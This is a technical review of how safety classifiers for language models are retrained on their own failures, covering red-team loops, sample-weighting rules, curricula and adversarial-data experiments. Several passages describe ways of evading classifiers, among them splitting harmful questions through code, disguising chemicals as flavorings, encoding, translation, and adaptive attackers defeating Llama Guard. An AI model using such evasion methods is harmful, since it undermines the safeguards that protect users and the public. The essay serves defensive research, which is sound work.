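# Training Safety Classifiers on Their Current Failures: Attack Curricula, Generalization and Forgetting

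## Safety classifiers, adaptive attackers and the case for training on failures

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or harmless. Companies that run large language models use these classifiers to screen what goes into and comes out of the chat model, and they block whatever is labeled harmful. Meta's Llama Guard is a well-known example, and much of the literature calls these models guardrails or guard models. Attackers keep finding inputs that a given classifier misjudges, and developers respond by retraining it on those inputs. Some developers use a failure curriculum, which means they choose or weight the training examples by how badly the current classifier does on them. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes a classifier harder to fool in general or only protects it against the kinds of attack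 it was trained on.

### From a score to a decision

An input classifier reads the prompt and can stop a request before the chat model writes anything, while an output classifier reads the response. In the system that Sharma, Tong and colleagues built at the AI company Anthropic (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025), the output classifier scores the response again after every token (a word or part of a word), and the software cuts the response off once a score crosses a set limit.

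Separate input and output classifiers can each be evaded. An attacker can get a harmful question past the input classifier by scattering it in pieces through a file of innocent-looking code. An attacker can also tell the chat model to refer to chemicals as food flavorings, so that the response looks harmless to an output classifier that doesn't have the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) documented both attacks and replaced the two classifiers with one that evaluates the response together with the prompt.

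A safety classifier gives each input x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the system blocks x when s(x) ≥ τ, where τ is a chosen threshold. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering τ can raise both rates but cannot reduce either. Recall alone is therefore a poor measure of a classifier, since one that blocks everything has a recall of 100%.

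*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that caught 98.0% of attacks when its threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate, and 95.8% when it was set for 0.1%. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 1,000 are attacks.

| | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 980 | 958 |
| Attacks missed | 20 | 42 |
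| Harmless prompts blocked | 9,990 | 999 |
| Share of blocked prompts that are attacks (precision) | 8.9% | 49.0% |
| F1 | 0.16 | 0.65 |

The stricter limit on false alarms doubles the number of missed attacks but flags about 9,000 fewer harmless prompts a day. On this traffic, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is much higher with the stricter limit. But on a balanced test set of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, the same detector's F1 is higher with the looser limit (0.985) than with the stricter one (0.978). Published F1 scores deserve some suspicion because they mostly come from test sets with a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic.

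Operators differ in how they balance catching attacks against blocking harmless requests. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds in their early tests so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic. For its later model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic widened what it calls the "safety margin", a band of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifiers block for greater assurance. A fair comparison between a classifier and its retrained version holds the false positive rate fixed, because a retrained classifier that gives every input a higher score will catch more attacks at the old threshold without being any better at telling them from harmless requests.

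### Attacks that change because the classifier exists

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". When a classifier protects a chat model, a jailbreak must get past the classifier and still be clear enough for the chat model to give a useful answer. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that get past the defense under a stated budget. The budget matters because an attacker with a hundred tries per question will have a much higher success rate than the same attacker with one.

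*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts and as few as 12% of disguised ones. An attack family is a group of attacks that share a technique, such as role play or encoding, and a variant is a modified member of a known family. The boundaries between families are partly convention. NIST files Base64, which writes text as a string of letters and digits, under "special encoding", and ROT13, which shifts each letter thirteen places, under "character transformation". *AdaptiveGuard* uses three broad groups: obfuscation, code and templates. A classifier trained on Base64 and tested on ROT13 has therefore faced a new family under NIST's scheme, but arguably just a variant under *AdaptiveGuard*'s. The meaning of "unseen attacks" depends on which scheme is used.

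A failure mode is a kind of input that the classifier systematically gets wrong, either attacks it misses or harmless text it blocks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail in commercial use at the Chinese security firm Sangfor, divides missed attacks into two types, a distinction that is useful in practice. Some contain a familiar harm in an unfamiliar form, such as a dangerous request rewritten in classical Chinese. Others are ordinary in form but contain a new kind of harm, such as requests for help with gambling that the guardrail had never learned to flag.

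Ordinary machine learning assumes that test data come from the same source as training data, and that the source does not respond to the classifier. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) dropped the second assumption in a study of spam. Filters learned which words marked junk mail, so spammers added innocent words and broke up the suspicious ones with punctuation. When the filters caught up, the spammers found new tricks. In the formal version, the adversary replaces a malicious message x with A(x), the lowest-cost modification that the classifier will pass, as long as the cost is smaller than the gain from getting through. A(x) depends on the classifier, so it changes when the classifier changes. Methods for ordinary drift do not cover this case because they let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier.

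The cost term has a counterpart in jailbreaking, because a jailbreaker gains little from a disguise that confuses the chat model, just as a spammer gains little from an advertisement garbled so badly that it stops selling. Cunningham and colleagues measured how much such disguises impair the model on a set of hard science questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 49% under one obfuscating attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers can look for disguises that impair the model less.

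Attacks also drift when nobody is targeting the classifier, because the jailbreaks popular on sharing sites change. Piet and colleagues collected jailbreaks and ordinary chats from ten months of 2023, trained a detector on the first month and froze it. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, even though the setup assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

Safety classifiers seem to do worse against attackers that deliberately adapt to them. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) put Llama Guard 3 in front of an agent built on the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and attacked it with requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks. For attack prompts prepared in advance, the guard cut the success rate from 25.6% to 8.2%. Against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that queries the defended system and revises its prompts, it cut the rate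 only from 50% to 39.9%, and against another such attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, only from 98.0% to 97.9%. Some of that gap exists because the adaptive attackers are stronger even without a guard, as the undefended figures show. The result also varies with the model behind the guard. When Kimi K3 replaced DeepSeek, Llama Guard 3 nearly halved X-Teaming's success rate.

An adaptive adversary is an attacker who observes the current defense and changes the attack in response. The idea comes from research on fooling image classifiers. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argued that running existing attacks against a new defense proves little, because their designers tuned those attacks against older defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the adaptive attack come after the defenders have completely specified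 the defense, and that the attack take account of any later changes to it. Developers who retrain a classifier every week therefore need to run a new test after each retraining.

### The red-team loop

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, distinguish reactive from proactive defense. Reactive defenders wait for an attack, analyze it and build a countermeasure. Proactive defenders simulate attacks on their own system and fix what they find before deployment. Developers of safety classifiers use both. When Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers for a week in February 2025, it kept them unchanged throughout, but the accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), noted that in live service the company could update them after discovering a vulnerability. By July 2026 there was a prominent case of a targeted fix. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable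 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, a new classifier in Fable 5 blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases", a figure that measures recall on one known technique.

Repeating this process creates a red-team loop. Each round starts with the current classifier, with parameters θₜ. People or an attacking program search for inputs that it misclassifies, and a person or another model labels them. Labelling is difficult because disguising a harmful request can garble it so badly that it is no longer harmful, and labelling the result "harmful" would teach the classifier to block harmless text. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, therefore count an attack as successful only if it preserves the intent of the original request. The developers then decide which labelled examples to train on and how much weight to give each one.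 They retrain the classifier, test it on attacks and on harmless text, and start the next round with the new parameters, θₜ₊₁.

In symbols, the retraining step is

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ Σᵢ wᵢ(θₜ) · ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ is a training example, yᵢ its correct label, ℓ the loss (a penalty for scoring the example wrongly) and wᵢ the weight of the example. If every wᵢ is equal, this is plain retraining on whatever data came in. In a failure curriculum wᵢ depends on θₜ and grows with the current classifier's error on xᵢ. A weight of zero leaves an example out, and drawing an example twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its weight, so selecting and weighting are really one step. That step is the subject here; the rest of the loop matters insofar as it feeds the step or tests its results.

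Qi and colleagues select for failures while generating the training data. For each training prompt, their attacker tries up to a fixed number of disguises against the current guard and stops at the first one that fools it. That version goes into training, or the last one tried if none succeeds. The batch therefore leans toward current failures without explicitly weighting them. The original prompt also enters the loss, with equal weight, to preserve performance on ordinary inputs. The Sangfor system adjusts its training mix explicitly, by grading each new batch with the deployed classifier and shifting the mix toward the label on which that classifier errs.

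### Training the classifier or hardening the chat model

Developers can also attack the chat model and train it to refuse. NIST lists this training and the detection of harmful exchanges as separate mitigations, and there are practical reasons to keep them separate. Piet and colleagues observe that a frontier model's safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks because retraining is slow and expensive, while a small classifier can be updated weekly. Ming and colleagues report that adapting a 1.7-billion-parameter guardrail to a new threat takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. Qi and colleagues add that safety training can make a chat model less useful and does not transfer to other models, whereas one guardrail can protect several. However, NIST warns that detectors can also be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

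The two kinds of training use many of the same methods, and much of the research on red-team loops concerns chat models. That research is relevant to classifiers where the mechanism is the same, such as how an automated attacker searches or whether new training erases the effects of earlier training. Its success and refusal rates are weaker evidence about classifiers, because a chat model has to compose a whole answer and a classifier only has to produce a score. The discussion below therefore uses results from hardened chat models only for the shared mechanisms.

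### Four premises

The case for failure curricula is seldom set out in full. It rests on four premises:

1. Examples that the classifier gets wrong teach it more than examples it gets right. The usual loss function suggests why. With cross-entropy, the push that an example gives to the classifier's raw output (before its conversion to a probability) is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct label. A harmful prompt that already scores 0.99 gives a push of 0.01, and one that scores 0.10 gives a push of 0.90.
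2. The loop finds failures like those that real attackers will use. This is the assumption behind all proactive defense: the simulated attacker has to search roughly where the real one will.
3. Fixes carry over to attacks that the classifier has not yet seen. Qi and colleagues aim for this by disguising harmless prompts along with harmful ones, so that the disguise no longer predicts the label and the classifier has to pick up the intent underneath.
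4. Earlier fixes last. A classifier that learns this month's attacks still stops last month's. Qi and colleagues start each round from the previous round's parameters for this purpose; other schemes use replay, which means training again on stored examples from earlier rounds.

The conclusion is that weighting training toward current failures gives more robustness per training example. The first premise alone implies only that a classifier trained this way would quickly learn the attacks in its training set. The second and third premises connect those attacks to the ones that will arrive after deployment, and the fourth allows the gains from successive rounds to add up.

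Because the conclusion is about improvement per training example, the classifier trained on its failures should be compared with the same classifier retrained on an equal number of examples chosen without regard to its errors. Both should be tested at the same false positive rate. Beating the frozen predecessor shows only that retraining helps, which hardly anyone disputes. Even a win against the retrained baseline would not settle whether the method takes less effort overall, since a failure that took an attacker many attempts to find is harder to obtain than an example drawn at random.

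## Rules for giving current failures more weight

The retraining step does not specify the weight wᵢ(θₜ). Most rules for setting it predate jailbreaking and come from research on video-game agents and image recognition. Developers can apply them at three points in the red-team loop. They can weight single examples, so that a prompt the classifier badly misjudged counts for more than one it nearly got right. They can weight whole attack families, so that while role-play attacks are getting past the classifier, every role-play prompt counts for more, including those it already catches. Or they can steer the attacker toward techniques that currently work, which changes which examples are available.

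A hypothetical example makes the rules easier to compare. A developer tests a classifier against three attack families. Role play gets past it in 60% of attempts, encoding in 20%, and translation into a rare language in 2%. The developer must divide a fixed number of training examples for the next round among the three.

### Prioritized replay

The best-known rule comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Such programs also use replay, and they used to draw their stored experiences evenly at random. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed drawing the surprising ones more often. The probability of drawing item i is

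P(i) = pᵢ^α / Σₖ pₖ^α

Here pᵢ is the item's priority, which is the size of the program's error the last time it trained on the item, plus a small constant that keeps every item's chance of being selected above zero. The exponent α sets how strongly priority affects that chance. At α = 0 all items are equally likely to be selected, and as α grows, selection concentrates on the items with the largest errors. For a game-playing program, the error is the gap between the value it predicted and a revised estimate based on what happened next. For a classifier, the natural substitute is its loss on a prompt, or the attack success rate for a whole family of attacks.

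| | Role play | Encoding | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Success rate before retraining** | 60% | 20% | 2% |
| Share of draws, α = 1 | 73% | 24% | 2% |
| Share of draws, α = 0.5 | 57% | 33% | 10% |
| Share of draws, α = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Share of draws, α = 1, 10% minimum | 61% | 27% | 12% |
| **Success rate after retraining** | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Share of draws, α = 1 | 12.5% | 50% | 37.5% |
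| Share of draws, α = 0.5 | 21% | 42% | 37% |
| Share of draws, α = 1, 10% minimum | 19% | 45% | 36% |

With α = 1, retraining on 1,000 examples would include only 24 translated prompts. In the invented case, translation attacks then become more successful, perhaps because the classifier forgot them or because the attacker improved. The rule increases translation's share only in the next round, after this has happened. In the rows with a minimum, each family is guaranteed 10% of the draws, and the remaining 70% is divided by priority. Translation then gets 117 examples in the first round instead of 24, and role play still gets 61% of the draws. In the second round, the minimum changes the shares much less because no family is close to being ignored.

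Drawing failures more often also changes what the training aims at. Schaul and colleagues treated this as a bias and corrected it by multiplying each training step by a weight

wᵢ = (1 / (N · P(i)))^β

where N is the number of stored items and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the correction to apply. (They also divide all the weights by the largest one, so that the correction only ever shrinks a step.) Take α = 1 and the full correction, β = 1. A role-play prompt is then 30 times as likely to come up as a translated one, but it moves the classifier only a thirtieth as far. On average the three families pull equally hard, exactly as if the developer had drawn them evenly, and prioritization affects only how fast and how smoothly the classifier learns. A developer who wants the finished classifier to be better on its current failures therefore has to leave some of the bias in. With β =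 0.5, the average pull is 57%, 33% and 10%, the same as for α = 0.5 with no correction. Schaul and colleagues started β at 0.4 or 0.5 and raised it to 1 by the end of training.

If the priorities are up-to-date losses, the average training step under the uncorrected rule reduces Σᵢ ℓᵢ^(1+α). At α = 0 this is the ordinary total loss. At α = 1 it is the sum of squared losses, so a prompt with twice the loss counts four times as much. For very large α, only the worst example matters. Raising α therefore shifts the objective from average performance toward worst-case performance.

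On 57 Atari games, prioritized replay raised a strong program's median score from 111% to 128% of the human level and about doubled its learning speed. Schaul and colleagues also ran a small test on a classifier, in which they removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard set of handwritten digits and left the test set balanced. Prioritized sampling, with α = 1 and no correction, beat uniform sampling and came close to a version that used information about which digits were rare. This supports the idea that classifiers learn more from their mistakes, but the labels were clean and nobody was attacking the classifier.

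### Ranks and staleness

Sampling in proportion to error has a weakness, which is that a few extreme errors can dominate the draws. Schaul and colleagues therefore tried a second version with priority 1/rank, where the item with the largest error has rank 1. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, built on this version to choose which levels of a computer game a program should practice on. Their rule mixes two distributions:

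P(i) = (1 − ρ) · P_S(i) + ρ · P_C(i)

P_S(i) = (1/rankᵢ)^(1/T) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/T)

P_C(i) = (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

P_S favors levels with high scores, and the temperature T controls how strongly. P_C favors stale levels, which the program has not played recently. Here c is the number of episodes played so far, and Cᵢ is the value of c when the program last played level i. The coefficient ρ sets how much the choice depends on staleness.

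With T = 1, role play gets 55% of the score-based draws, encoding 27% and translation 18%. These shares would be the same if role play succeeded 21% of the time instead of 60%, because ranks don't reflect how far apart the success rates are. If the developer tested role play and encoding one round ago but last tested translation eight rounds ago, the staleness shares are 10%, 10% and 80%. With ρ = 0.1, translation's total share then rises from 18% to 24%.

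Across 16 games, average test scores were 28% higher than with even sampling. The gains appeared only when the rule used both scores and staleness, probably partly because Jiang and colleagues set T = 0.1 for these games. By the formula, that setting gives the top-ranked level about 99.9% of the score-based draws, so nearly all the variety in the replayed levels must come from the staleness term.

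*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses the rule and describes it as widely adopted. Its score is the program's error in predicting its own results, which behaves differently from a classifier's loss. On a hopeless level the program correctly predicts failure, so the error is small and the level gets a low priority. The largest errors come from levels at the edge of the program's ability, and in two maze environments the rule moved from easier to harder levels without being given their difficulty. A prompt that a classifier cannot learn, by contrast, keeps the highest loss, so the same formula would select it again and again. The original rule also has no worst-case guarantee, as *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) points out before modifying it to provide one.

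### Focal loss

Focal loss puts the weight into the loss function, so the developer doesn't need to change the sampling. Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, needed it for detectors that examine around 100,000 locations in an image, nearly all of them empty background. Each easy location contributes a tiny loss, but together they overwhelm the few that contain an object. The formula is

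FL = −(1 − p)^γ · log(p)

where p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The second factor is ordinary cross-entropy. The first shrinks the loss on examples that the classifier already gets right, and γ sets how fast. Lin and colleagues found that γ = 2 worked best. At that setting an example with p = 0.9 has a hundredth of its ordinary loss, while one with p below 0.5 loses at most three quarters of it.

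Ordinary cross-entropy already strongly favors failures, as the three families show. If each family supplies the same number of prompts, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.1 for every attack it misses and 0.9 for every attack it catches, then role play accounts for 67% of the total cross-entropy loss, encoding for 26% and translation for 7%. Under focal loss with γ = 2, the shares are 73%, 24% and 2%, almost the same as for prioritized replay with α = 1. Switching from cross-entropy to either method therefore adds less emphasis on failures than the formulas might suggest. Focal loss mainly removes the influence of attacks that the classifier already catches, and those examples may be keeping its miss rate on translation attacks low.

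Focal loss optimizes a reweighted average over examples. The weights don't depend on which family an example belongs to, so a rare family with moderate errors can still get less total weight than a common one.

### Weighting whole families

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, aims directly at the worst family. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into known groups and minimize the largest of the groups' average losses:

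min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

E_g is the average over group g. Training only on the worst group at each step proved unstable, so their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for every group and updates it by multiplication:

q_g ← q_g · exp(η · ℓ_g) / Σₕ qₕ · exp(η · ℓₕ)

The step size η controls how quickly a high loss ℓ_g raises the group's weight, and the denominator makes the weights sum to 1. In practice, the algorithm updates the weight of each new example's group, then takes a training step with that weight.

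With the success rates as losses, equal starting weights and η = 1, one update gives role play 45% of the weight, encoding 30% and translation 25%. After ten updates at the same success rates, role play has 98%. If retraining then changes the rates to 5%, 20% and 15%, encoding needs 27 more updates to overtake role play, even though role play attacks now succeed least often. This delay hardly matters in ordinary use, because the algorithm makes thousands of updates in a training run. It could matter a lot in a red-team loop that measures success rates once a week.

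Of the three classifiers in the experiments, the only one for text was a version of the language model BERT. It had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, sentence pairs containing words such as "never" are usually labeled as contradictions, so the classifier can rely on those words instead of comparing the sentences. Sagawa and colleagues divided the pairs into six groups, according to which of the three labels they had and whether they contained such a word.

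| Accuracy on the worst group | No weights | Fixed weights by group size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (sentence pairs) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| Photographs of birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Photographs of faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |

On text, fixed weights that favored small groups did slightly worse than no weights, while weights that followed the loss gained 11 points but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. This is good evidence for letting the weights depend on current errors. However, the test groups were the same as the training groups, so these results are only weak evidence of how such weights would perform on a new family.

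The gains also depended on stopping training early or penalizing large parameters. Without such limits, the text classifier fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group, and worst-group test accuracy was only 66.4% with group DRO, against 65.7% with ordinary training. Once every training loss is close to zero, there are no failures left to give more weight. Safety classifiers built from language models are large enough to memorize a batch of jailbreaks in the same way, so developers should measure each family's success rate on attacks that were not used for training.

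Someone also has to define the groups. The Sangfor guardrail adjusts its training mix toward the label it gets wrong, which is a crude form of group weighting with two groups. Finer groups direct the training more precisely, but each has fewer examples, and small groups are easier to memorize.

### Label errors and stale scores

These rules all treat a high loss as a sign that the classifier has something to learn. But a mislabeled example also has a high loss, and it looks like a permanent failure.

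As the classifier improves, labeling mistakes make up a growing proportion of its recorded failures. Suppose the developer tested the translation family on 1,000 prompts, and in 10 of them the translation garbled the request into something harmless but the label remained "harmful". The classifier correctly lets these 10 through, but the test counts them as misses, so they make up half of the 20 recorded misses. If retraining cuts the genuine misses from 10 to 1, the bad labels make up 10 of the remaining 11. Among role play's 600 misses, the same 10 bad labels would be less than 2%.

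Focal loss gives little protection against mislabeled examples. If the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 0.02, the example keeps 96% of its loss. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which reduces the influence of large errors because they may be outliers. Weighting examples by rank limits how far an extreme error can stand out, but the mislabeled example still ranks first. Under group DRO, bad labels raise the weight of the whole family they belong to. A family with many of them keeps a high loss whatever the classifier learns, so its weight keeps growing.

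Schaul and colleagues considered using the recent change in an item's error as its priority. This would lower the priority of items on which the program makes no progress, including mislabeled ones. In preliminary tests it did no better than using the error itself, though they note that their games contained little randomness. The idea is probably worth trying again for jailbreaks.

Scores can also go stale, because prioritized replay updates an item's priority only when it draws the item. An example that once looked easy may not come up again for a long time. If the developer in the running example kept the old scores after retraining, role play would still get 73% of the draws, though its attacks now succeed only 5% of the time, and translation would get 2%, though its attacks succeed 15% of the time. Rescoring stored prompts takes little compute, since the classifier needs only one pass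 over each. But those prompts are attacks on the previous version, so the developer has to run the attacker again to measure how vulnerable the new version is, and this step usually takes the most compute.

### Hardest first or easiest first

The rules so far mostly train the classifier on its largest errors from the start. Research on adversarial training, in which an image classifier trains on deliberately altered pictures, produced an argument for starting with milder alterations. The usual attack in that research, projected gradient descent, changes the pixels in a series of small steps that each raise the classifier's loss, so more steps make a stronger attack.

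Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, observed that classifiers trained on the strongest attack from the beginning seemed to overfit to it and did poorly on test images. Their schedule begins with unaltered images and adds one attack step whenever accuracy has stopped improving for ten passes through the data. This saved training time but did not improve robustness, because the classifier forgot weaker attacks as it trained on stronger ones. Cai and colleagues then filled each batch with equal numbers of examples from every strength reached so far, which works like the minimum share in the three-family example. Accuracy under the worst attack they tried rose from 46% to 69% on one image dataset and from 40% to 76% on another. Some of that improvement came from rounding the pixel values rather than from the order of training.

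Friendly adversarial training, which *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) introduced, adjusts the difficulty for each image. The attack runs for

tᵢ = min( t*ᵢ + K, T )

steps, where t*ᵢ is the first step at which the classifier gets image i wrong, K is a small number of extra steps and T is the maximum. A weak classifier makes mistakes early and so trains on mild alterations. As it improves, the attack has to run for longer and the examples become harder without a fixed timetable. The survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) explains the motive. Strong attacks push an image far across the boundary between two classes, into the region of ordinary images of the other class, and a classifier that has to fit both will do worse on ordinary images.

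A close parallel in text is a disguise that garbles a request until it is no longer clearly harmful. Qi and colleagues train their guard with an attacker that stops at the first disguise that works, so it in effect follows the friendly rule with K = 0.

Training can use mild examples and still weight some of them heavily. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) multiplies the penalty on each altered image by 1 minus the probability of the correct label, so the least robust images count most. It also offers a version that gets its altered images from the friendly rule with K = 2, which controls their difficulty. A red-team loop can set difficulty and weight separately, and it seems sensible to be cautious about difficulty and more aggressive about weight.

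### Replay and curricula against jailbreaks

Researchers now use prioritized replay for language models too. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with a nearly unchanged version of Schaul and colleagues' formula. Two recent systems apply related rules to jailbreaks, but to harden chat models rather than classifiers.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, train one language model to act as both attacker and defender. A judge model scores each answer from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the defender's reward is r = (5 − score)/4. The attacker gets 1 − r, which steers it toward whatever currently works. When r is below 0.5, the system stores the attack prompt in a pool of failures. It chooses which ones to replay by the priority

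(1 − rᵢ) + c · √( ln N / (nᵢ + 1) )

where rᵢ is the latest reward on attack i, nᵢ is the number of times the system has replayed it, N is the number of attacks in the pool and c = √2. After each replay the system tests the attack again, and it deletes the attack from the pool if the reward has reached 0.5.

The first term favors worse failures, and the second favors attacks that have rarely been replayed. With these settings, the second term is much stronger. The pool settles at about 80 attacks. An attack gets a bonus of 2.96 if it has never been replayed and 2.09 if it has been replayed once. The first term can only be 0.75 or 1, because the system stores only attacks with scores of 4 or 5. For the first few replays, the rule is therefore closer to cycling through the attacks than to replaying the hardest ones first. The emphasis on failures comes mostly from which attacks enter and leave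 the pool.

Wang and colleagues compared this priority rule with evenly random draws from the same pool and with no replay at all. Averaged over six kinds of attack, the success rates were:

| Chat model | No defense | Self-play without replay | Random replay of failures | Priority replay of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 68.4% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
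| Vicuna-7B | 81.3% | 9.4% | 8.4% | 6.5% |
| Mistral3-8B | 74.9% | 6.5% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

Self-play accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The priority rule halved the remaining attack success rate on Qwen and Llama, but on Mistral random replay was slightly better against three of the six attacks. The Vicuna result is uncertain because one attack's success rate is 10.1% in this comparison and 5.1% in the paper's main results. The hardened Qwen, Llama and Mistral models refused about a quarter of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Models with four other defenses refused more, but the comparison omits the undefended models.

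ACE-Safety, the system of Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack-Defense Co-Evolution for LLM Safety Alignment*, concentrates on steering the attacker. The attacker rewrites a harmful request repeatedly, choosing each time among eight strategies such as role play or emotional manipulation. At each stage s of the rewriting it picks the strategy a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √( Σₖ N(s,k) ) / ( N(s,a) + 1 )

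Q is the strategy's average harmfulness score so far, N is the number of times the attacker has tried it, and c is a constant. P is a prior estimate that is higher when the attacker has high confidence in its rewrite and the defender seems unlikely to refuse. The search spends most of its attempts on strategies that beat the current defender, but still tries the others occasionally.

In each of four rounds, the defender trains on three sets of examples. The normal set holds the current attacker's successful attacks on the current defender. The asymmetric set holds its successful attacks on the previous round's defender, which is weaker and so yields more examples. The hard set implements the failure curriculum. To build it, the system has the newly trained defender answer the previous round's training prompts again and keeps those that the judge still counts as jailbroken. An old example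 therefore has weight 1 if the defender still fails on it and 0 if it doesn't. This rule has no exponent to tune, but it doesn't protect against judging errors, since a wrongly judged prompt can stay in the hard set round after round.

Across four chat models and three attacks, the average attack success rate fell from 65.1% to 8.8%, compared with 11.9% for the next best defense. Li and colleagues report that removing either the hard or the asymmetric set noticeably weakened the defender, but they show this only in a chart. Removing a set also leaves less training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of hard examples from the effect of having more examples.

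### A learned choice of failures

The nearest recent counterpart on a classifier comes from outside safety. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, train a second, small model to decide which kinds of failure are worth training on. The classifier does the same sentence-pair task as the BERT model in the group DRO experiments. A language model writes new sentence pairs, and the system keeps those that the current classifier gets wrong. Three judge models must then all agree with the intended label. This is a direct defense against bad labels, though it probably also discards borderline cases from which the classifier could learn. A clustering program sorts the remaining failures into groups, and the small model selects some of them. Each selected group k contributes

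nₖ = B · |Fₖ| / Σⱼ |Fⱼ|

examples, where B is the total budget, |Fₖ| is the number of failures in the group and the sum covers the selected groups.

If the developer in the three-family example had made 1,000 attempts with each family, there would be 600, 200 and 20 failures to choose from. Selecting all three families gives shares of 73%, 24% and 2%, the same as prioritized replay with α = 1. But the small model can also drop a family altogether. Its reward is based on the retrained classifier's validation results, with deductions for forgetting and for the cost of the data. It can therefore learn to leave out a common failure when more training on it isn't worthwhile, which none of the fixed formulas can do.

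Kazoom and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.6% on one dataset, from 75.0% to 81.0% on a second that people had written to fool such classifiers, and from 54.7% to 72.0% on a third, MultiNLI. They also report better results than with a fixed threshold for choosing failures or with untargeted synthetic data, which is a more relevant comparison than accuracy before and after. The gain on MultiNLI is the largest but the least convincing, because the BERT model of Sagawa and colleagues averaged about 82% there after ordinary training. A classifier that starts at 54.7% could therefore improve a lot without a special focus on its failures.

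## Failures found by people: is adversarial data better than ordinary data?

Researchers tested the first premise, that a classifier learns more from examples it gets wrong than from examples it gets right, most carefully between 2019 and 2022. They paid people to try to fool a text classifier, trained it on what those people wrote, and compared it with a classifier trained on text from writers who weren't trying to fool one. The classifiers were small by today's standards, and the attackers wrote insults and trick questions rather than jailbreaks. These experiments are still the cleanest comparisons because several of them used equal amounts of adversarial and ordinary data.

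"Adversarial data" can mean either everything people wrote while trying to fool a classifier or only the attempts that succeeded. Even the failed attempts differ from ordinary data, because people write differently when they are trying to fool a classifier.

### Three rounds of insults

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a BERT classifier trained to recognize offensive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that they considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. Workers saw the classifier's verdict immediately and had two tries for each of five points. After collecting 1,000 such messages, Dinan and colleagues retrained the classifier on them and let workers attack the new version, repeating this for three rounds. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the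 original classifier and the latest one.

For comparison, they collected three batches of 1,000 offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat. They added nine harmless chat messages for every offensive one in both datasets, and every retrained classifier also kept training on the Wikipedia comments. The F1 scores were:

| Test set | Wikipedia only | 1 ordinary batch | 2 ordinary batches | 3 ordinary batches | 1 adversarial round | 2 adversarial rounds | 3 adversarial rounds |
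|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 81.3 | 78.9 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary messages | 68.1 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 85.3 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 51.7 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 71.8 | 79.0 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 10.8 | 26.4 | 31.8 | 0 | 64.4 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 12.3 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 32.1 | 0 | 59.9 |
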